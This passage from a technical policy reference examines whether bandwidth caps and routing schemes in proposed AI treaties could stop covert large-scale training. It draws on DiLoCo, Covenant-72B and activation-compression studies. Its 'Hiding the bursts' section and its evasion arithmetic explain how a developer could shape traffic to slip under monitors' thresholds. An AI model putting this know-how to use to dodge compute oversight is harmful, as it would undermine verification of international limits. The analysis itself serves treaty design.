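Only the third step uses the links between groups. The accumulated change has one number per parameter, so it is as large as a gradient, but the groups exchange it only once every *H* steps.

The main experiment used eight copies of a model with 150 million parameters and an *H* of 500. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same computation and data. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts new text better. Lengthening the interval between synchronisations from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The longest interval tested was 2,000 steps.

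### Streaming, overlap and four-bit numbers

The original DiLoCo sends everything at once while the chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

- *Streaming.* The groups divide the model into fragments of three layers and synchronise one fragment at a time. For a model with 24 layers, this cuts the peak data rate by a factor of eight.
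- *Overlap.* The groups continue training while a fragment is in transit, then blend the result into their newer parameters. In a test on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps made the loss (the prediction error) less than 0.2% worse.
- *Low precision.* Each number takes up only four bits during the exchange. The receiving group adds the numbers up at 32 bits, and quality did not suffer.

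They then trained a billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, with two copies and an *H* of 100. The copies exchanged 11 terabytes in total, compared with 4,418 for ordinary data parallelism, and the final loss was the same. The longer interval accounts for a factor of 100 in this 400-fold reduction, and the smaller numbers account for a factor of four.

The average data rate that a group needs is

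average bandwidth = *V* ÷ (*H* × *t*),

where *V* is the number of bytes it sends per synchronisation and *t* is the time a training step takes. Streaming and overlap don't change this average. They remove the peaks and the waiting, so a link barely faster than the average is enough. To get under a lower cap without slowing down, a developer has to compress the data more or synchronise less often.

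A larger model has more data to send, but its training steps also take longer. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second kept the chips busy 95% of the time for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits a second.

### Training over the internet

Several organisations have used these methods to train models on computers that communicate over ordinary internet connections. An early example is *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), with four copies of a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Synchronisation took up 6.9% of the training time. Later runs were much larger:

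| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Steps between exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers (112 H100s) | 100 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at a time, usually with eight B200s each | 30 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | Partial exchanges in the background |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for the first two. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which ran for 40 days at 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster. The run also split each copy of the model across several participants, which is a different way around a cap.

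Covenant-72B is the most relevant to a link limit because every participant held a complete copy. Its compression works on blocks of 4,096 numbers. From each block, a participant sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It keeps the remainder and adds it to the next round's changes, a technique called error feedback. Compared with sending every number at 32 bits, the saving is

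(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

An update to the whole model is then only about 2 gigabytes. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and needed an average of 70 seconds to synchronise, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which don't fit the other figures. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits a second takes about 145 seconds, and each participant also has to download everyone else's update. The times would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes a second. Either way, the average rate over a whole round was low, at about 1.6 megabytes a second for uploads and up to 30 for downloads.

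Scher and Thiergart's cap assumes a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic. Covenant-72B, the best large run so far, achieved about 2,200-fold on the same basis (a factor of 30 from synchronising less often and 73 from compression, counting from 16-bit gradients). The assumption is therefore too favourable to the developer by a factor of about five, but not absurd.

The finished model roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 70B. It scored 67.1 against 65.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different text, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls Covenant-72B the largest published run based on DiLoCo, but training Llama 3.1 took about 80 times as much computation.

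Large developers have reasons of their own to improve these methods. In simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), training across separate sites was about as fast as training on a single site, while ordinary data parallelism over the same distance was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers how far smaller contributors could scale training before reaching the limits of the internet. A treaty evader could use the results of this research, although none of it is aimed at evasion.

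### The cost of adding more copies

The main drawback of low-communication training is that model quality falls as the number of copies grows. The copies diverge while they train separately, and averaging several good models doesn't necessarily produce a good one.

In the original DiLoCo results, going from eight copies to 64 used eight times the computation but barely improved the model, lowering perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that, with a fixed amount of training text, more copies produce a worse model. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces part of this decline in quality to the optimiser inside each copy, which estimates statistics from a smaller batch and so gets noisier results. Better methods may reduce the problem. In *SPICE* (2026), copies exchange fewer numbers with more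 partners, which improves quality when bandwidth is tight and limits the decline as the number of copies grows.

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate this loss. A proposed treaty would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to register it. Rahman asks whether a developer could instead train a large model on many smaller, unregistered clusters over 100-megabit internet connections within about two years. The simulator multiplies several losses together. Useful computation falls by 2% to 10% from synchronising rarely, by about 1% from compression, and by 10% to 85% from having many copies.

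| Computation equal to | Clusters | Slowdown factor | Hardware cost | Computation after quality discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴ operations) | 7 | 1.7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | 101 | 3.9 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 (3.8 × 10²⁵) | 625 | 6.6 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The quality discount applies because a small cluster can only hold a small model, which the developer then trains on far more text than is efficient. A central cluster could reach the same quality with less computation. Rahman's figures don't really support his conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. His run at the scale of GPT-5 uses 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is equivalent to only 1.9 × 10²⁵ after the discount. He considers the discount too harsh for models trained on moderately more text than is efficient,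 but this model gets 31 times the efficient amount.

The results for hundreds of clusters are also long extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger, with up to 250 times as many copies. He generally chose pessimistic assumptions about how well the methods scale. One of these, 16-fold compression, was exceeded in the Covenant-72B training run, and he then raised it to 150-fold in the simulator.

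The loss from extra copies is far less than a factor of a hundred, which is the important point for a link limit. Treaty groups would also need fewer copies. By Rahman's figures, a GB200 rack has about ten times the computing power of one of his clusters, so a developer with such racks would need only a tenth as many copies for the same run.

Bandwidth matters much more once it gets very low. The simulator gives these hardware costs for a run of 10²⁵ operations:

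| Connection | Clusters | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 16 | $13 million |
| 100 megabits | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 megabits | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

The last jump is suspiciously large. Synchronising a third as often would cut traffic to a third, and the simulator's penalty for the longer interval should be only a few per cent. Still, the table suggests that the difference between a 1 gigabit cap and a 10 megabit cap could be very large.

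Rahman nevertheless advises against bandwidth caps, because a government would have to slow everyone's internet to slow a secret cluster running on household connections. That objection doesn't apply to declared data centres, where inspectors can check each group's uplink.

He is more hopeful about fixed sets, which he expects to block the communication DiLoCo needs. But a fixed set still has a slow connection to the outside, and DiLoCo was designed for slow connections. If the outside limit were the 1 gigabyte a second mentioned earlier, each set would have 80 times the bandwidth that Rahman gives his clusters. Fixed sets would therefore need a much lower outside limit to stop this kind of training.

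### A trillion parameters through a 1-gigabit uplink

Lucid Computing's proposed cap is 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second for a rack of 72 GPUs. No published test covers low-communication training under such a cap, so the arithmetic that follows is this reference's own. It assumes a model with a trillion parameters and an exchange at one byte per parameter:

10¹² bytes ÷ (1.25 × 10⁸ bytes per second) = 8,000 seconds,

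or about 2.2 hours. With overlap, the rack keeps training during that time. Lucid Computing estimates its training speed at 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If each step covers 4 million tokens and the model is dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters, a step takes

6 × 10¹² × 4 × 10⁶ ÷ (2.88 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 83 seconds,

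so the rack completes about 96 steps per exchange. If the model is a mixture of experts with only 40 billion parameters active for each token, a step takes 3.3 seconds and the rack completes about 2,400.

Published runs synchronised every 30 to 500 steps, so the dense model's interval is well within the tested range. Each copy would process 384 million tokens between exchanges, which is reasonable compared with about 260 million in the original DiLoCo experiment. The mixture of experts would synchronise every 2,400 steps, which is longer than any interval in that experiment, and each copy would process 9.6 billion tokens between exchanges, so the developer would have to compress the data further.

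With Covenant-72B's compression, an update to a trillion parameters shrinks from 1,000 gigabytes to about 27. The bandwidth formula then gives these averages for the data leaving a rack:

| Exchange | Dense model | 40 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter, every 100 steps | 120 MB/s | 3,000 MB/s |
| Covenant-72B's compression, every 30 steps | 11 MB/s | 273 MB/s |
| The same compression, every 500 steps | 0.7 MB/s | 16 MB/s |

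A cap of 125 megabytes a second would not slow the dense model. It would slow the mixture of experts by a factor of about two at Covenant-72B's settings, but a somewhat longer interval between exchanges would remove that delay. At the same settings, a cap of 1 megabyte a second would slow the dense model by a factor of 11 and the mixture of experts by a factor of 273. Exchanging every 500 steps would remove the dense model's slowdown at this lower cap.

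Nobody has shown that compression this strong works with an interval this long, let alone on a trillion parameters. Incoming traffic could also be a problem. In Covenant-72B, each participant downloaded everyone's updates, so incoming traffic grew with the number of model copies. A computer outside the racks could average the updates first, but the average of many sparse updates has far fewer zeros and would need compressing again.

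Memory is less of an obstacle. Lucid Computing assumes that training needs at least 8 bytes of memory per parameter, or 8 terabytes for this model. A rack's GPUs have 13.5 terabytes. CPU memory can hold the extra data that DiLoCo keeps between rounds.

### Does random routing help?

Lucid Computing's random router adds little to its cap as a limit on DiLoCo, although Lucid claims that the two would prevent even models that fit in one rack from expanding efficiently to several. By Lucid's own formula, if only a fraction *f* of the racks can use a message of *s* bytes, delivering it takes *s* ÷ *f* bytes of incoming capacity on average. Data that only one rack in 36 can use therefore takes 36 times as much capacity to deliver. But DiLoCo sends the same average to every rack, so *f* = 1 and the router adds no overhead. Collecting the updates is also easy, because the router doesn't randomise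 answers.

Random delivery wastes some transmissions unless the developer uses an erasure code. If 100 racks need the same piece of data and the outside computer sends it 100 times, about 37% of the racks will still miss it because others receive it more than once. An erasure code turns the data into a long series of coded pieces, and a rack can rebuild the original from any sufficiently large selection of them. Almost every piece is then useful to whichever rack receives it. Lucid Computing lists erasure coding among the tricks that can't beat its router, which is right for data that only a few racks need but not for data that all of them need.

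Lucid Computing's estimate that DiLoCo would be at least 350 times slower doesn't support the claim either. The estimate is for a model of 60 trillion parameters, which is far too large for one rack. The whole slowdown comes from splitting the model, because the estimate assumes, in the developer's favour, that synchronisation between copies takes no time. Lucid Computing also overlooks Covenant-72B when it gives the largest public run of this kind as about 10 billion parameters.

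### Hiding the bursts

In the four-GPU test, the monitor caught DiLoCo by its bursts, which the developer had made no attempt to spread out. The model had 8 billion parameters, so at two bytes each a full exchange is 16 gigabytes. At the peak rate of 200 megabytes a second, that takes 80 seconds. At a constant 1 megabyte a second, it takes

16 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

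There is then no burst to detect. Streaming and overlap make this possible, because each fragment can travel while the chips continue training.

How much this harms the model depends on the number of fragments. If the data flow evenly, each fragment is in transit for *H* steps divided by the number of fragments. A model with 108 layers has 36 fragments, so with an exchange every 100 steps, each fragment takes about three steps to arrive. Douillard and colleagues tested delays of up to 20 steps, so this is well within their range. A model with 24 layers has only 8 fragments, so with an exchange every 500 steps, each takes more than 60 steps, which is far longer than they tested.

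A steady 1 megabyte a second would still trigger Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alert for hourly volume. The developer could slow down to 0.56 megabytes a second, at which each exchange would take eight hours, or two hours with four-bit numbers. With Covenant-72B's compression, it would take less than seven minutes. Rahman points out that a developer with spare bandwidth can also add random variations and pauses to give the traffic almost any shape. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider total volume a more reliable signal than momentary speed, but it exposes training only if the permitted volume is lower than training needs.

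## Can a model too large for one group be split across several?

In low-communication training, each group has to hold a complete copy of the model. A model too large for one group has to be split, with different layers in different groups, so data for every token has to cross the capped links. Under a cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second, this would slow a very large run by a factor of roughly a hundred to several thousand. By the same estimate, compressing the data with the strongest published method would reduce the slowdown to a factor of about 12 if the random router in Lucid Computing's layout works, and eliminate it if the router doesn't. Researchers have so far tried this compression only on small models.

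### Memory for training and for inference

To serve a model, a group needs enough memory for the parameters and for the texts it is working on. At one byte per parameter, Lucid Computing's example model uses 6 of the 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory in a GB200 rack, which leaves about 7 terabytes for users' texts.

Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: a 2-byte working copy, a 2-byte gradient, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two 4-byte running averages that the optimiser uses to calculate each update. Lucid Computing's figure of 8 bytes assumes less precise numbers. Even at 8 bytes, a rack that can serve a model with 6 trillion parameters can train one with only about 1.7 trillion in its GPU memory, or 3.8 trillion if it also uses its CPU memory.

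The model in Lucid Computing's slowdown estimate is ten times as large as the one the racks serve. At 8 bytes per parameter, it needs

60 × 10¹² × 8 bytes = 480 terabytes.

This would fill the GPU memory of 36 racks, or all the memory of 16. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would fill the GPU memory of 71 racks.

An operator could also hide extra solid-state drives in the racks and keep part of the training data there. Each copy of the model could then be split across fewer racks, but the run would be slower because the chips would have to read and write tens of terabytes at every step. Lucid Computing's layout therefore limits each rack's storage as well as its memory.

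### The traffic between stages

The worst way to split the model is to store a share of the parameters on each rack and have the rack download the rest whenever it needs them. Each rack would have to download about 120 terabytes per training step. That would take 11 days under the cap, while the computation would take about nine seconds.

Pipeline parallelism needs much less traffic. The developer puts each of the *S* stages of the pipeline in a different rack. (*S* stood for the target slowdown earlier.) All the experts of a layer stay in the same rack, so expert traffic never crosses the boundary. At each boundary, a token's activations go forward and a gradient of the same size comes back. Each is a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden width. With *S* − 1 boundaries, the traffic per token is

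2 × (*S* − 1) × *d* × bytes per number.

Lucid Computing assumes a width of 16,384 and 2 bytes per number, so each crossing takes about 32 kilobytes. With 36 stages, each token causes 2.3 megabytes of traffic, although it represents about four bytes of text. The developer can't skip most of these exchanges the way DiLoCo skips most gradient exchanges, because a stage can't start until its activations arrive.

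### Lucid's bound on the slowdown

Lucid Computing turns this into a lower bound:

slowdown ≥ *τ* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* ÷ (*f* × *β*)

- *τ* is the number of tokens per second that a rack would train on without a cap. It is 12,000 for a model that uses 4 trillion of its 60 trillion parameters for each token.
- *S* is the number of stages.
- *b* is the data per token at each crossing, 32 kilobytes.
- *β* is the cap, 125 megabytes a second.
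- *f* is the fraction of racks that can use a given message. It is 1 if the developer can choose which rack receives it.

The numerator is the average traffic that a rack would receive at full speed, and the denominator is the useful traffic that the cap lets in. With 36 stages and no random routing, the result is

12,000 × 70 × 32,768 ÷ (125 × 10⁶) ≈ 220.

The random router makes *f* much smaller. If the developer uses all the memory of 16 racks for each copy of the model, only one rack in 16 holds the stage that a message is meant for:

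12,000 × 30 × 32,768 ÷ (125 × 10⁶ ÷ 16) ≈ 1,500

Each rack would then train on about eight tokens a second instead of 12,000, a slowdown of about 1,500 times. Compressing the activations fourfold reduces the slowdown to about 370 times, which is where the claim of "at least 350" comes from. A developer who used only GPU memory would need 36 stages, and without compression training would be about 7,800 times slower.

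Lucid Computing considers a run of 40 trillion tokens, which 440 unrestricted racks could finish in three months. With a 370-fold slowdown, the same run would take 10,000 racks about four years.

The slowdown depends on the type of model, because the cap limits tokens per second rather than computation. A dense model of the same size would use all 60 trillion parameters for every token, so its slowdown would be 15 times smaller. The developer wouldn't finish sooner, since tokens per second would be the same, but the model might learn more from each token.

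These figures come from the AI-generated appendix to Lucid Computing's brief, which describes them as engineering estimates rather than proofs. At least one step is wrong. The appendix ignores the data that copies of the whole pipeline exchange with one another, about 2 megabytes per token, as negligible next to the activations, but the activations come to only 1 to 2.3 megabytes per token. The omission favours the developer, so the bound still holds.

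The assumptions about the backward pass also favour the developer. Avraham and colleagues, who trained the Pluralis-8B model over the internet, had to return each gradient to the machine that had processed the token in the forward pass. Copies of a stage diverge between synchronisations, so a different copy would calculate a slightly wrong gradient. With at least 100 racks behind the router, a message has at most a 1% chance of reaching a particular rack, far less than one in 16. The developer would therefore have to synchronise the copies constantly or accept less accurate gradients.

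### When the bound weakens

The appendix gives a factor of about 140 if two speculative assumptions both hold: that eightfold compression doesn't harm the model, and that a model with 60 trillion parameters can be unusually narrow. (A width of about 12,000 instead of 16,384 reproduces the figure.)

The factor falls to about 25 if the operator decides which racks share a router. The operator could put a hundred racks that all hold the same stage behind one router. Every rack the router picked would be suitable, so *f* would be 1 and the router would have no effect. Lucid Computing calls this the most important remaining risk and wants an auditor to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After a reshuffle, the developer would have to move 14 to 30 terabytes of training data per rack to restore the old arrangement, which would take 30 to 70 hours under the cap.

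The bound is also lower for a smaller model. Suppose the new model is only twice as large as the one the racks serve, with the same width and the same proportion of parameters in use. It would fit in four racks, and about one rack in three could use a given message. The formula gives a slowdown by a factor of about 300, or 75 with fourfold compression.

### SWARM and AQ-SGD

SWARM, which Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, trains a model split into a pipeline of stages on unreliable machines with slow connections. Several machines hold each stage, and each sends its results to any machine holding the next stage, preferably a fast one. When some machines drop out, others move to different stages. Its developers trained a model with a billion parameters, shared between layers, on cheap GPUs with links below 200 megabits a second.

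SWARM benefits from what Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. Doubling a model's width doubles the data sent per token across each boundary but roughly quadruples the computation per token in each layer. Wider models therefore need less bandwidth for the same amount of computation.

The main obstacle to this kind of training in Lucid Computing's layout is that a computer outside the racks can't choose which rack the router sends its request to. This is much worse for a developer than SWARM's random choices, because SWARM chooses only among machines that hold the right stage. The layout otherwise suits this kind of training surprisingly well. In Pluralis-8B, which used a system similar to SWARM, the machines with GPUs never sent activations to one another. Avraham and colleagues describe how a separate computer without a GPU sent a request to a machine with the first stage, received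 the activations as the answer, and sent them on to a machine with the second. Racks that only receive requests and return answers could fill the role of those GPU machines.

AQ-SGD, a 2022 method from Wang, Yuan and colleagues, compresses activations. When a model processes a training text for the second time, its activations are usually similar to those from the first time, so a machine can send just the changes, using 2 to 4 bits per number instead of 16. The appendix's fourfold and eightfold compression figures come from this method. However, the results are for fine-tuning models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In pre-training, a model processes most texts only once, so there are usually no earlier activations to compare with.

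### Compressing activations during pre-training

Activations are harder to compress than gradients. An error in one copy's gradient may cancel out when the copies are averaged, but an error in the activations goes straight into the next stage, which adds its own error. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Protocol Models*, tested common ways of compressing data a hundredfold, such as sending only the largest numbers. None produced a usable training run.

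Ramasinghe and colleagues at Pluralis Research developed a method that changes the model instead. Each layer of a language model adds something to a token's data rather than replacing them. Their method restricts the layers to adding combinations of the same 40 patterns. Forty numbers can then describe everything the layers have added to the data, which are 4,096 numbers wide. The receiving machine combines these 40 numbers with the token's starting value, which it can look up itself, to rebuild the data exactly. They call the method lossless for this reason, and any harm to the model comes from restricting the layers.

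A model with 2 billion parameters trained as well over links of 80 megabits a second as an uncompressed one did over links of 100 gigabits a second. A model with 8 billion parameters, spread over four regions of the world with links of 60 to 350 megabits a second, trained as fast as an uncompressed model in a single region. An uncompressed model spread over the same four regions was 13 times slower.

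Other groups have developed alternatives:

- Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, put a small compressor at the end of each stage and a decompressor at the start of the next, and train both along with the rest of the model.
- *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a similar bottleneck. The reported 128-fold compression counts from 32-bit numbers, so it is 64-fold by the 16-bit standard of the other work.
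- Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, let each boundary learn its own set of patterns. They call the method MAPL.

Pluralis-8B is the largest of these models to have had a long training run. Avraham and colleagues divided it into seven stages and reduced the numbers sent between stages from 5,120 per token to about 51. They used 32 bits for each number instead of the usual 16, so the amount of data fell about 50-fold rather than 100-fold.

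| Source | Largest model tested | Compression from 16 bits | Slowest links | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasinghe and colleagues | 8 billion | 100× | 60 Mbit/s | Equal to uncompressed |
| *IOTA* | 1.5 billion | 64× | Not given | Slightly slower learning than at lower compression |
| Aboudib and colleagues | 2 billion | 128× | 80 Mbit/s | Perplexity 21.77, against 21.75 uncompressed |
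| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | about 50× | 200 Mbit/s | Close to a central run |
| Janson and colleagues | 1 billion | 8× | Not tested | Loss 1.4–2% higher |

### How much quality does compression cost?

Janson and colleagues tested subspace networks themselves and got much worse results than those in the table, where strong compression seems to do almost no harm. With a billion parameters and only eightfold compression, the loss rose from 2.68 to between 3.05 and 3.08, or about 14–15%. Their uncompressed model with half as many parameters reached 2.84 using about a quarter of the computation, so compression had wasted more than three-quarters of the computation. With MAPL, the loss was 2.72 to 2.73, which by the same comparison wastes roughly a third.

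The results probably disagree partly because the models were trained with different optimisers. Ramasinghe and colleagues used the long-standard AdamW, while Janson and colleagues mostly used a newer optimiser called Muon. Aboudib and colleagues found that models trained with Muon learn faster but spread their activations over more dimensions, so the activations can't be compressed as much. Frontier developers would want the best optimiser available, so the Muon results are more relevant.

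This also affects the record of 128-fold compression. Aboudib and colleagues trained the compressed model with Muon and the uncompressed one with AdamW, so the better optimiser may have hidden harm from compression. In a shorter test with AdamW for both, the compressed model had a loss of 4.05 after 12 hours, against 3.86 for the uncompressed one on fast links. The long runs used a single GPU, so they measured compression's effect on the model but not how well a real pipeline works.

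Janson and colleagues had difficulty going beyond eightfold compression too. They reached 16-fold by also replacing groups of numbers with entries from a shared codebook. The loss was still only 2–3% higher than the uncompressed model's, but the average score on four tests fell from 44.1 to about 32.5, close to the roughly 31 expected from guessing. It is hard to see how both results can be right, and the researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

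### Does the cap still hold with compression?

Dividing the bound by the compression factor gives the following slowdowns for the 60-trillion-parameter model split into 16 stages, under a cap of 125 megabytes a second. These figures don't account for any loss of quality.

| Compression | With random routing | Without random routing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 94 |
| 4× (assumed in the bound) | 370 | 25 |
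| 8× (MAPL) | 190 | 12 |
| 50× (Pluralis-8B) | 30 | 1.9 |
| 128× (ResBM) | 12 | None |

With random routing, the cap still slows the run at every level of compression in the table, but at the highest level the slowdown is far less than a factor of 100. If more than 600 copies of the pipeline could train together without harming the model, 10,000 racks would finish the run of 40 trillion tokens in about seven weeks instead of four years. Without random routing, strong compression makes the cap almost useless.

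Lucid Computing says its calculation assumes the developer uses the best published methods for reducing traffic, but it includes nothing beyond AQ-SGD. It lists strong compression of activations in pre-training only as a future risk, although Ramasinghe and colleagues had already reported a hundredfold reduction in 2025. The claim that the factor is at least 350 is therefore too confident. If 8-fold compression is the most that works at full quality, the factor is about 190, which would still be a strong deterrent.

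Copies of the pipeline also have to synchronise, and this traffic matters once the activations are small. Each of the 16 racks holds 3.75 trillion parameters, and an update to them is about 100 gigabytes with the compression used for Covenant-72B. If the copies synchronise every 100 steps, with 4 million tokens per copy in each step, this takes 49 megabytes a second. Activations at 128-fold compression take another 92, and the total of 141 is slightly above the cap. Synchronising every 500 steps would reduce the total to about 100 megabytes a second, so the run could continue at full speed. With random routing, synchronising at that interval would raise the slowdown factor only from about 12 to 13.

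A lower cap would restore the deterrent. To slow the run a hundredfold despite 128-fold compression, the cap would have to be about 15 megabytes a second with random routing. That is enough for a rack that serves ordinary text, but not for one that handles mostly images. Without random routing, the cap would have to be about 0.9 megabytes a second, and even text would need compressing. Random routing therefore allows a cap about 16 times higher. It is much less useful against DiLoCo, because there every rack can use the same update.

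### What remains unproven for frontier models

Nobody has tested strong activation compression on a model like the one in these calculations, which has about 7,000 times as many parameters as Pluralis-8B and 30,000 times as many as the model with 128-fold compression. The tested models were also dense, or close to it, and a mixture of experts might need more numbers to describe what its many experts add. A developer evading a cap would also have to combine compressed activations with infrequent, compressed synchronisation. Training for Pluralis-8B combined the two, but with fewer stages and at a far smaller scale.

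Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models should make this easier. If *L* is the number of layers in a stage and *c* the compression factor, the computation for each number sent grows in proportion to

*L* × *d* × *c*,

so wider models and deeper stages both need less bandwidth for the same computation. Compression may improve as well. Their model with a billion parameters needed 40 numbers per token at a width of 2,048, and Pluralis-8B needed only 51 at a width of 5,120. If this trend continued to a width of 16,384, about 70 numbers would be enough, a reduction of more than 200-fold. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and they don't claim a general law.

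The argument about computation per number sent is sound, but the bound already accounts for it, since *τ* falls as each token takes more computation. The main uncertainty is whether compression works. A government that wanted to rely on a cap could pay for a direct test by training a mixture-of-experts model with a few hundred billion parameters twice, with and without hundredfold compression, using the best optimiser for each run. Until someone does this, it would be cautious to set a treaty's cap as if the compression works.

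## How much can be trained inside one permitted group?

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a link limit has no effect on training that stays inside one group. Within months, a rack of 72 current chips can exceed the training ceiling in one prominent treaty draft, although it would need more than a century to complete a frontier training run. Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict because it can use several groups at once with very little traffic between them.

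### What one rack can train

Lucid Computing estimates that a GB200 rack trains at 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes

10²⁴ ÷ (2.88 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or 40 days. This is probably optimistic. The estimate assumes that the rack achieves 40% of a theoretical maximum equal to that of 364 H100s. The 40% comes partly from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, but Lucid Computing applies it to 8-bit arithmetic. Rahman's figures make a GB200 rack worth only about 160 H100s, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 both averaged about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. Multiplying these gives 6.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, at which the same run takes six months.

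The limit of 10²⁴ operations comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers. The treaty would ban any larger training run, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Post-training, which means further training of a finished model, would have a lower limit of 10²³. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so using less precise numbers would not raise a developer's limit.

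| Run | Operations | One rack, Lucid's rate | One rack, slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft's approval threshold | 10²² | 10 hours | 2 days |
| Draft's post-training ceiling | 10²³ | 4 days | 19 days |
| Draft's training ceiling | 10²⁴ | 40 days | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 20 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years | 19 years |
| Lucid's example of a new frontier run | 10²⁷ | 110 years | 500 years |

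Scher and colleagues set the ceiling slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, which they considered close to the state of the art in August 2025. A single rack could repeat that run. Training the model's 671 billion parameters at 16 bytes each would take up 10.7 of the rack's 13.5 terabytes of memory. An owner with 2,800 racks could do 2,800 such runs at once, because a link limit restricts the size of a run but not the number of runs.

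Smaller groups would bring the limit closer to the draft's ceiling. At Lucid's rate, eight GB200 GPUs would take about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations. But together they have only 1.5 terabytes of memory, a quarter of what the weights alone of Lucid's example 6-trillion-parameter model take up. Groups that can serve the largest models can therefore also train models above the ceiling. A treaty with this ceiling would need some other way to check what happens inside each group.

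### Growing racks and faster chips

The fast zone has grown from a server with eight H100s to a rack of 72 GPUs, and Cankaya expects it to reach 576 GPUs. Scher and colleagues list the CloudMatrix 384, a Chinese system with 384 chips, among the clusters that owners would have to declare. The times below are for a training run of 10²⁴ operations inside one fast zone.

| Fast zone | Lucid's assumptions | Slower rate |
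|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 5 years | 10 years |
| 72 GB200 GPUs | 40 days | 6 months |
| 72 Vera Rubin GPUs | 10 days | 46 days |
| 576 GPUs as fast as the GB200's | 5 days | 23 days |

The Vera Rubin row relies on NVIDIA's projection of a fourfold gain, which covers only large mixture-of-experts models and comes from the seller.

A treaty that allowed "one fast zone" per group would have become about 20 to 45 times looser from the H100 server to the GB200 rack. A limit of 72 chips would stop larger racks from loosening the treaty, but faster chips would still loosen it, fourfold in the case of Vera Rubin. Petrie and colleagues' limit on operations per second avoids both problems. However, owners would have to put newer chips in ever smaller groups, which might no longer have enough memory for the models their customers want. The parties would then face pressure, for lawful reasons, to raise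 the limit.

### Reinforcement learning across several groups

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program. With several groups of chips, one step works like this:

1. Most of the groups run copies of the model and generate attempts.
2. They send the attempts, which are mostly text, to the group that does the training.
3. The training group adjusts the model's parameters so that successful attempts become more likely.
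4. It sends the changes to the other groups, which update their copies.

Generating attempts is inference, which a link limit has to allow. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes over 70% of the time. Only updating the copies of the model involves sending much data. In the paper's test, sending a full trillion-parameter model from one cloud region to another took 87.5 minutes.

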